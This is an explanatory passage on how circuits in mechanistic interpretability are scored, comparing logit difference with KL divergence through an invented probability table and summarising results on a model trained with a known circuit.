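CMD asks a circuit to match the model's logit difference, which is less than matching its predictions. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues had already considered a stricter alternative. Earlier work on the name task and similar ones used the logit difference, which those researchers meant to maximise. Conmy and colleagues point out that a circuit's logit difference can be above or below the model's, so the change can have either sign. KL divergence avoids this:

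$$D_{KL} = \sum_t P_N(t) \log \frac{P_N(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

where $P_N(t)$ and $P_C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two agree on every token. Conmy and colleagues also report that their automated search did worse with the logit difference.

An invented example shows how the measures differ, treating all tokens other than the two names as one:

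| | "Mary" | "John" | Other tokens | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| First circuit | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.31 |
| Second circuit | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.33 |

Maximising the logit difference favours the first circuit, while matching the full model's logit difference favours the second. The second circuit gets a perfect ratio of 1, although its most likely continuation may not be a name. Both circuits score poorly on KL divergence. The best measure depends on the question, since someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between the two names may not care about the other tokens.

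KL divergence can become infinite when a computer rounds a tiny probability down to exactly zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found this problem, so it reports differences in scores or probabilities in its main results. It notes that its experiments with KL divergence led to the same broad conclusions.

Testing a circuit is similar to measuring a surrogate's fidelity, because researchers can compare the circuit's answers with the model's. However, they have to replace the rest of the model to run the circuit, and the result depends on what they replace it with, whereas measuring a surrogate's fidelity leaves the network intact.

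Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model trained to carry out the name task with a known circuit, because neither CPR nor CMD shows whether a circuit is the right one. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method, edge attribution with slopes averaged from the activations, scored 0.81. Replacing each connection in turn, which had the best CPR and CMD on the name task in GPT-2, scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random estimates. They suggest that this method may sometimes do badly because its long running time limited them to fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time may miss how they act together.
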